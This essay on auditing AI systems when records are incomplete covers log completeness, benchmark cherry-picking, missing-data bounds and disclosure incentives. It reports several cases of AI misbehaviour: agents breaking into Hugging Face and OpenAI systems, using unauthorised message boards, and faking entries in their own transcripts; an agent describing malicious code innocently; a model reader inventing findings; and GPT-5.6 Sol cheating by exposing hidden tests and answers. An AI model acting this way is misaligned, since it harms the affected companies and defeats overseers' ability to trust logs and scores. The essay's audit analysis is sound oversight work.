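In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They had far more records than they could read, but those records still had gaps.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The Indian Express reports that they could study the logs only in the company's offices. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigation covered about a week. It left out the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which had begun in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13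 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that this later intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

The investigators initially received about 80 transcripts, and about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only 3, although OpenAI later traced 6. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

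For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another 6 to a likely author. They concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing because some transcripts ended early and the agents' containers (the isolated software environments they ran in) had sometimes reset and wiped recent entries.

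The larger set changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, so an agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler fakes. An auditor therefore has to check whether the audited system could write to its own log, a risk that tamper-evident logs are meant to reduce.

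Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It left a large amount of data out of a draft figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent gave a malicious code change an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI readers were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

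METR also couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, although the investigators noticed no lies. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand. Their figures for the completeness of the transcripts are more convincing than their descriptions of the agents' motives. Tracing a message to its author is a narrow task whose result someone can check, while a summary of motives depends on which passages the AI reader showed them.

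### Filling gaps from other records

Records that the auditee doesn't control are especially useful. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline of the intrusion, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a sandbox, a rented computing environment that the agent had used, and matched those logs with logs from its own platform. An action that appears in both sets of logs is better supported than one that appears only in a transcript from OpenAI. The timeline and METR's transcripts both record the agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July.

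This evidence is also limited, because the 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, and it used AI models to decode many of the agent's encrypted commands. In its earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that it analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

The council's auditor could similarly check the log against the provider's bill. If the provider charged for 430 requests and the council's log contains 400, at least 30 are missing. The auditor can also draw 100 requests at random from the provider's records and look for them in the log, just as the investigators traced messages to transcripts. These checks can't reveal answers that neither company recorded.

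Auditors can sometimes recover missing times. The transcripts from OpenAI had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had obtained the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions.

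In the first section's undated log, 12 of 400 answers were certainly wrong, and another 40 were right or wrong depending on the date. Suppose the auditor can date 30 of those 40 from the documents they cite, and 5 of the 30 turn out to be wrong. The log then contains between 17 and 27 errors, which narrows the error rate from 3%–13% to 4.3%–6.8%. The auditor still can't tell whether the rate is below 5%.

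### Sampling and double reading

An auditor with too many transcripts to read can read a random sample, or check the work of an AI model that reads them all. Searching for suspicious words helps find examples but can't replace the random sample. The first set of transcripts from OpenAI came from such a search and contained less than a third of the relevant activity.

An AI reader can raise false alarms and miss errors, so checking it takes two steps. Suppose it reads 5,000 of the assistant's answers and flags 200 as wrong. A person checks all 200 and confirms 120, which would give an error rate of 2.4% if the AI reader had missed nothing. The person then reads a random 300 of the 4,800 answers it passed and finds 3 wrong, or 1%. That suggests it missed about 48 errors, which brings the total to 168 and the error rate to 3.4%. Because the sample contained only 3 errors, the true rate could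 be anywhere from about 2.6% to 5.2%.

Both false positives and missed cases occurred in the Hugging Face investigation. A scan for agents that had considered alerting a human produced 10 results, but only 3 to 6 were genuine. The scan for faked entries missed several known fakes, so METR expects the true number to be higher than 96.

People miss things as well. To estimate how many, the auditor can have two people read the same answers separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reader found 24 of the second reader's 30, or 80%. If that reader also found 80% of all the errors, the total is

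40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they probably missed about 4.

The calculation assumes that an error missed by one reader is no more likely to be missed by the other. If another 20 errors are too subtle for either reader to notice, the estimate is still 50 when the true total is 70. Two copies of the same AI model probably overlook many of the same things, so a person or a different model makes a better second reader.

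### Running the system again

The auditor could also replay the disputed question by putting it to the assistant again under the same conditions. This requires the same model snapshot, system prompt, documents and settings, so a poor log makes replay difficult too. The provider may also have retired the model, and a live web search may return different pages.

Because answers vary from run to run, the auditor should replay the question many times. If in 30 of 100 replays the assistant says that nothing will change, the resident's account is plausible. If it never says so, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of such an answer. But an assistant that answers 50,000 questions a year will give many unlikely answers, so this wouldn't prove her wrong. Replays show only how the assistant tends to answer, so the auditor still needs a record to establish what it told her.

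Replay is harder still when agents interact. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Even with that model, they would have had to recreate the exchanges between about 1,200 agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. METR also wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents.

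### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log entry must contain. A provider could therefore argue that its logs comply even if they omit the retrieved documents or the system prompt.

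The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum would not solve the problem in *Bridges*, because a police force in the EU could keep everything on the list and still have no record of the people who walked past without triggering an alert.

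Article 19 sets how long the provider must keep the logs, and Article 26 does the same for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so after a few years an authority may be able to read how the system was supposed to work but have no record of what it did.

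Keeping logs for six months would not be enough for the resident's dispute, which began eight months after she received the answer. If a claim comes up for review once a year and residents have another month to object, the council should keep its logs for at least 13 months.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the dates for the high-risk rules. Under the amendment, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Since the housing assistant probably isn't high-risk, even an EU council might never have to keep these logs for it.

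### Keeping records without keeping too much

Residents' questions to a housing assistant can reveal their debts, illnesses and family problems, and data-protection law limits how much of this the council may keep. A 1998 British law required personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" and let organisations keep it only as long as its purpose required, according to an annex to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bridges*. Current EU and British law has similar rules, known as data minimisation and storage limitation.

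These rules allow the council to keep logs for audits and complaints, but it should decide on those purposes in advance and keep only what it needs for them. The possibility that a record might be useful one day doesn't justify storing every conversation forever.

How many full entries the council needs to keep depends on what the auditor wants to know. A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If the council keeps full entries for 5% of its 50,000 annual questions, the auditor has 2,500 answers, and an estimated error rate of 3% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But the council could reconstruct only one disputed answer in twenty. To settle individual complaints, it needs a full entry for every answer, at least until the deadline for complaints has passed.

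Different parts of an entry can have different retention limits. After 13 months, the council could delete the question and answer but keep the date, component versions and type of outcome, which say little about the resident. It could also keep a hash of the answer, so that if the resident later presented her own copy, the council could check that it was genuine without having stored the text. The council should compute the hash with a secret key, because otherwise someone could guess a short answer and confirm the guess by hashing it.

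While the council needs the full text, it can use sealed storage, which means encrypting the entries and giving the key to someone outside the team that runs the assistant, such as the council's data-protection officer. That person opens an entry only for a complaint or an audit, and records who saw it and why. This protects residents from casual browsing but can slow urgent investigations, as Anthropic's privacy rules did in 2025.

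The council also needs a way to stop automatic deletion when a dispute begins, which lawyers call a legal hold. The resident's complaint should immediately trigger a hold on her entry, the documents retrieved for it and the provider's matching record. The council's contract has to require the provider to keep its record, because the provider may delete its own logs much sooner. In the Tesla case, the car detected a serious crash within minutes, so an automatic hold on the server copy could have spared the plaintiffs years of searching.

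## How does leaving out results mislead an audit?

Even if the council has a complete log of its assistant's answers, the auditor may see only some of the results. People leave out results in four main ways, and each can be honest:

| What they leave out | How it could happen at the council | Honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| All but the best run | The contractor tests ten system prompts and reports the highest score | It had to choose one for residents |
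| Failed or invalid runs | An employee drops the answers from a network outage | The outage had nothing to do with the assistant |
| Some of the tasks | The test has no questions with photographed letters | The test software can't upload images |
| Some periods or material | The auditor gets the logs for May but not April | The council hasn't yet removed personal details from April's logs |

### The best of ten runs

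Suppose a model's true score is 50% and its developer tests it on 100 random questions. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If the developer does ten independent runs with new questions each time and reports only the best, the reported score averages about 57.7%. This is because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 5 = 7.7. The average best score grows quickly over the first few runs and then slowly:

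| Number of runs | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% |
| 50 | 61.2% |

The council could pass its audit in the same way. In the original audit, a system with a 5% error rate had only about a p = 3.6% chance of making 12 errors or fewer. But if the council ran k = 10 such tests and showed the auditor the best one, the probability would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ≈ 30%.

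An auditor who knows about all ten runs can make this correction. Using all 4,000 answers would be better still, because it would reduce the standard error from 1.1 percentage points to about 0.3.

Teams can also leave out whole studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. If the AI system has no effect and each trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, the team has a 14% chance of getting at least one false positive.

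Developers usually repeat a benchmark with the same questions. The scores then vary less than they would with new questions each time, because the model gets some questions right in every run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The gap between each combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% with one harness, but its best run reached 26.4%. A developer who reported only the best run could easily present that difference as an improvement.

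Picking the best attempt at each task raises a score much more than picking the best complete run. Another model in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is a fair figure for a user who can try five times and can tell which attempt worked, while the 34.4% is more relevant for a user who can't tell.

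Researchers can also choose among prompts, models and scoring methods. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and others the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. The cost of recruiting participants limits this search in experiments on people, but another run with an AI model may take seconds and cost a few cents.

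### Private tests before the release of Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated LMArena, the voting website where an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let companies test several anonymous models and published scores only for the models that the companies released.

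It is unclear how much a company gains by leaving out results. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They can't both be right, because the gain should increase with the number of variants. Singh and colleagues also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

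LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up two effects. A company may find a variant that is really better, which a benchmark should help it do, or it may pick one that scored well by chance.

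LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds much less than 50 or 100 points. The best of 50 identical models should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. With 27 identical variants, the gain would be about 10 points. Meta's variants presumably differed, so any further gain would have been partly real. The confidence intervals for the two identical Aya models also overlap, and a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't refute Singh and colleagues' complaint that a company can keep the lucky score and hide the other one.

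LMArena also points out that new votes after the release reduce the bias, since luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to them. The bias shrinks gradually if the score combines old and new votes. If 3,000 early votes overstate the score by 11 points and 2,000 new votes are added, a bias of roughly 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 points remains.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. Willison, who has no model on the leaderboard, was also disappointed that LMArena ignored the unpublished scores in its first reply. Those scores would help outsiders judge how well companies build models.

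Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026. Companies can still test several unreleased variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. The test of a public model can't be stopped once it begins. If a model collected votes before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This should remove much of the luck from the score, but the policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried.

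### The 23 missing tasks in GPT-4.1's score

OpenAI handled missing tasks well when it launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the company reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It explained that it had left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions couldn't run on its infrastructure. If those 23 count as failures, the score is

0.546 × 477 / 500 = 52.1%.

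OpenAI gave both figures and named all 23 tasks, so readers could work out the best-case score, 56.7%, which assumes the model solves all 23. They could also compare GPT-4.1 with another model on the same 477 tasks.

Leaving out tasks was fairly common. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Epoch AI used 484. Anthropic later fixed the problems that had led it to leave tasks out and used all 500. Such differences can change a ranking. A model that solved 270 of the 500 tasks would score 54.0% and rank below GPT-4.1, which scored 54.6% by solving about 260 tasks from a smaller set.

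An auditor should ask whether the reason for leaving out a task is related to the model's performance. If the test computer can't install the software for a task, every model is affected equally. But if a run exceeds a time limit, the model may have written slow code, and dropping the run would then hide a real failure. SWE-bench Verified is now mostly of historical interest for leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended another test.

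### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes an auditor has every run but can't easily decide which ones to count. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this person to a new hire or an outside contractor, who would need longer than someone familiar with the work.

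METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
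|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because they depend on how the auditor counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the auditor discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% time horizon in the first case, exactly at it in the second and well within it in the third.

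Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed. This may underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score, whether or not it cheats. Discarding the runs in which it cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in the remaining runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, this removes mostly runs that would have failed and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

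METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend on which attempts METR recognises as cheating, and METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The upper end of the interval for the second method, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

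METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. This is plausible, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company being audited. If METR had published only its standard figure, readers would have thought the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, the comparison made in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. They would not have known how much this depended on how METR treated cheating.

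### Half of Facebook's American users

An auditee can also leave out data by accident. Facebook gave the research consortium Social Science One a large dataset on how people viewed, clicked and shared web links. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (The New York Times, September 2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. The company had left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect.

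Researchers had used the data for about two years. According to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently suspected that Facebook was deliberately undermining them.

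In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected Facebook data that included users missing from the original data. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. If the missing users had made half of all the clicks, 4% of their clicks would have gone to fake news, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%. Leaving these users out had made Facebook look worse, which fits the company's explanation that the omission was a mistake.

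Facebook had disclosed that its dataset contained only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. This limit distorted the results even more, because fake news is more likely to reach that number. In a representative sample from the research firm Nielsen, 2.5% of clicks on Facebook went to fake news. When Allen and colleagues kept only the links that were also in Facebook's dataset, the share rose to 7%. They could study this effect because they knew about the limit, but they couldn't study the effect of the missing users until Giglietto found the error.

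Companies also limit what an auditor may examine, as OpenAI did with the dates of the Hugging Face investigation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. The auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of the company's assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. An audit this narrow can still be useful, but a customer who hears only that HireVue was audited may think the audit covered everything.

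An audit can also mislead if its timing is known in advance. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found them cleaner during inspection periods. If the council knows which week the auditor will test its assistant, employees may check the uploaded rent limits more carefully that week. An unannounced test is fairer to residents, although it makes a version freeze harder to arrange.

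### Six ways to deal with missing results

Auditors can use several measures together, because each leaves some kinds of selection undetected:

| Measure | What an auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of every run started | Unreported runs and variants | Runs on an account outside the register | Record-keeping, possibly less exploration |
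| Exclusion rules fixed in advance | Runs dropped because of their results | Bias in the rules themselves | Planning, and amendments when something unexpected happens |
| Full denominators | The number of missing runs and tasks | Whether the missing ones were harder | A few more lines in the report |
| Results under each exclusion rule | A conclusion that depends on one rule | Runs that nobody recorded | More analysis and no single headline figure |
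| Random sample drawn by the auditor | Hand-picked examples | Anything missing from the list sampled | Access to the full list |
| Reruns | Lucky scores | Tasks missing from every run | Time and computing costs |

A register works best if the test software makes an entry before each run starts, because a person who makes the entry afterwards can easily forget a disappointing run. The entry should include the time, the purpose, the question set and the configuration manifest, and the software can add the result later. The auditor can check the register against the provider's records, just as with the log.

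Some developers may object that a register discourages exploratory testing. If every bad result goes on a permanent record, they may avoid the tests most likely to find one. *Reproducibility* (2025) offers some evidence that advance commitments are burdensome. It reports that preregistration, publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting data, can cause stress and lengthen projects. Researchers still recommend it overall.

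Vaccaro's proposal allows researchers to explore, but they must state in advance which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one may be ordinary work, but readers need to know about it. The council's contractor could likewise try as many system prompts as it likes and record them as exploratory. The auditor would then test the chosen prompt on new questions, so that luck in the earlier tests can't improve the result.

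A final test works well for estimating an error rate but less well for finding rare failures. If an AI assistant reveals private information in one conversation in 1,000, a final test of 400 questions has a 67% chance of missing the problem. An exploratory test that found it is then better evidence, so the auditor should see exploratory failures too. The auditor can agree to keep the details confidential so that developers have less reason to avoid looking for failures.

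Fixed exclusion rules also need some flexibility. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a preregistered audit that logged 147 amendments. The researchers kept every negative result, and they stopped and redid four defective launches. Logging changes to the plan is much better than making them without telling anyone, but 147 amendments are a lot for a reader to check. For each one, the reader most needs to know whether the researchers had already seen results that it would affect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether the developers set their criteria for excluding tasks in advance.

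A rule fixed in advance can still produce a fragile result, as METR's standard treatment of cheating did. The auditor should therefore report what happens under other reasonable rules. In the first section's example, the council handed over 400 transcripts with 12 wrong answers and set aside another 30 as technical faults. Suppose those 30 contain 12 wrong answers, 10 right ones and 8 cases in which the assistant gave no answer at all:

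| Rule | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all 30 | 12 / 400 | 3.0% |
| Exclude only the 8 without an answer | 24 / 422 | 5.7% |
| Count the 8 without an answer as wrong | 32 / 430 | 7.4% |

The council claims that at most 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, so the second rule fits best, and under that rule the claim fails. The third rule would fit if the council had promised that residents would get a correct answer at least 95% of the time.

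Reruns are the most direct check on a lucky score. If the developer who reported the best of ten runs must rerun the test on 100 new questions, the score has about a 7% chance of reaching 58%. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs from the start. Terminal-Bench 2.1 asks for at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

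Reruns and random samples would not have uncovered the error in Facebook's data, because they would have drawn on the same incomplete dataset. To find such an error, an auditor needs a second source, like the public figures Giglietto used. The council's auditor could compare the number of conversations in the log with the number of visits the council's website recorded.

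## What may an auditor conclude from incomplete evidence?

A second source can show that answers are missing from a log without showing their content. Suppose the provider billed the council for 1,000 answers in the week of 1 to 7 June 2026, but the council's log contains only 900. The auditor checks all 900 and finds 18 wrong, or 2%. The council's 5% claim covers all 1,000 answers, so it would be a mistake to report 2% and mention the gap only in a footnote.

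### Best case and worst case

If all 100 missing answers were right, the error rate for the week was 18/1,000, or 1.8%. If they were all wrong, it was 118/1,000, or 11.8%. The log is compatible with every rate in between. The claim that the error rate was no higher than 5%, or 50 wrong answers, holds only if at most 32 of the missing answers were wrong.

The economist Charles Manski has developed the general theory of such ranges. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the range an identification region. If a share m of the answers is missing and the error rate among the rest is e, then

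(1 − m)e ≤ true error rate ≤ (1 − m)e + m.

The width of the range always equals m, the share of answers missing from the log, however many answers the auditor checks. If the council's software loses one answer in ten, the log will contain 45,000 of the year's 50,000 answers and the range will still be ten percentage points wide. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates this problem from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Only better data can narrow the range. With a 2% error rate among the logged answers, the council could lose at most 30 answers in 1,000 before the worst case exceeded 5%.

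The range from 1.8% to 11.8% is too wide to settle whether the council's claim is true. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because such ranges were too wide to be useful. Still, an auditor who reports a narrower range has added an assumption, and readers should know what it is. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The calculation also narrows the disagreement between the council and the auditor to whether more than 32 of those 100 answers were wrong.

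### Assumptions that narrow the range

An auditor can choose from many assumptions between knowing nothing about the missing answers and treating them like the others:

| Assumption about the 100 missing answers | Wrong answers among them | Error rate for the week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wrong at least as often as the logged answers | 2 to 100 | 2.0% to 11.8% |
| Wrong at most five times as often as the logged answers | 0 to 10 | 1.8% to 2.8% |
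| Wrong as often as logged answers to the same type of question | About 6 | 2.4% |
| Wrong as often as the logged answers | 2 | 2.0% |

Statisticians call the assumption in the last row "missing at random". Researchers use it widely, but Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It would be reasonable here if the council had set its software to log a random 90% of answers, but much less so if the log failed when the service was busy, because a busy service may also send more questions to the error-prone fallback model. The auditor can't test the assumption from the log alone, since it contains no information about whether the missing answers were right.

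It is somewhat easier to defend the assumption that missing answers are wrong as often as logged answers to the same type of question. Suppose the provider's bill shows which requests included a photograph. The log contains 800 answers to text questions, 8 of them wrong, and 100 answers about photographed letters, 10 of them wrong. Another 40 answers to text questions and 60 about photographs are missing. If the logged error rates of 1% and 10% also apply to the missing answers, about 6 of those would be wrong. This estimate accounts for the larger share of photographs among the missing answers, but they could differ from the logged ones in other ways that the bill doesn't show.

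A limit of "five times as often" is arbitrary, so the auditor should also report how high the ratio can go before the claim fails. The claim holds unless the missing answers are wrong more than 16 times as often as the logged ones, because 32% is 16 times 2%. That ratio will probably seem far-fetched to a reader who believes a full disk caused the gap, but perhaps not to one who suspects that an employee deleted complaints.

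Some assumptions are easier to test because the data can contradict them. Suppose the log lost 5 of the 500 answers from Monday to Wednesday and 95 of the 500 from Thursday to Sunday. The auditor found 10 errors in the first period and 8 in the second. The worst-case ranges for the error rate are 2.0% to 3.0% in the first period and 1.6% to 20.6% in the second. If the assistant was equally reliable all week, its error rate should lie in both ranges, so it was about 2% to 3%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 500 raises the upper limit to about 4.6%, still below 5%. If the second range had started at 6%, the ranges would not have overlapped, and the auditor would have had good reason to reject the assumption of equal reliability. Manski shows that data can refute this kind of assumption but never "missing at random".

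The best remedy is to recover some of the missing answers. Manski notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the trade-off between strong conclusions and credible ones, and here even a small sample would help a lot. Suppose the provider kept its own copies for 30 days and lets the auditor pick 20 of the 100 missing answers at random. If all 20 are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 12 of the 100 were wrong. The upper limit for the week then falls from 11.8% to 3.0%. Even with 3 wrong answers among the 20, the limit would be 5.0%, just low enough to support the claim. The auditor has to choose the 20 rather than use answers that residents happened to save, because people are more likely to save an answer that caused them trouble.

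### When silence is bad news

The calculations so far have ignored motive. If the council still has the 100 answers and refuses to show them, the refusal is itself evidence.

Suppose ten contractors offer the council an assistant. Each has a result from an independent test, with error rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. A contractor can keep its result secret but can't fake it. If all ten stayed silent, the council would expect an error rate of 5.5% from each. The five contractors with rates of 5% or less would therefore gain by publishing. The council would then expect 8% from each of the other five, so those with 6% and 7% would publish too. That would leave 8%, 9% and 10%, with an average of 9%, so the contractor with 8% would publish, and then the one with 9%. Only the worst contractor has nothing to gain from publishing, and the council can work out its result from its silence.

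Economists call this "unravelling". The argument goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). It works only if, among other conditions, the audience knows that the information exists and publishing it costs nothing (*Disclosure models*, lecture slides, 2025). If publishing is expensive, a contractor with a mediocre result may keep quiet to save money.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also fails if the silent party may have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing about a bad one. Buyers can't tell a hidden bad result from an inconclusive test, so they rate a product that did badly somewhat higher than they would if they saw the result.

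Records that an auditee may have lost honestly have the same effect. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% probability that an assistant is bad, meaning that it breaks its 5% limit. Councils never show bad results, and they show good ones unless they have lost them. Out of 1,000 such councils, 200 have a bad assistant and stay silent. If councils honestly lose 10% of their records, 80 of the 800 with a good assistant are silent too. So 200 of the 280 silent councils, or 71%, have a bad assistant. If they lose half their records, 400 good ones are silent, and the share falls to 200 out of 600, or 33%. In general, for a prior probability b and an honest loss rate ℓ,

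P(bad | silence) = b / (b + (1 − b)ℓ).

If records never disappear, silence proves that the assistant is bad. If they always disappear, silence means nothing and the probability stays at 20%.

Bad record-keeping therefore protects a council with a bad assistant and harms one with a good assistant, because the second council is less often able to prove that its assistant is good. An auditor should check the council's own estimate of how often it loses records against records that nobody has a motive to hide, such as the log of visits to the council's library pages on the same server. If that log is complete for the same week, an honest loss becomes less likely. The auditor should also disclose the 20% prior, because the result depends on it. With a 5% prior and a 10% loss rate, the council's silence would raise the probability only to 34%.

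### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a practical test of these ideas because outsiders often can't tell whether an audit exists. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers in the city can't use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website.

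The main number in such an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law.

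For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

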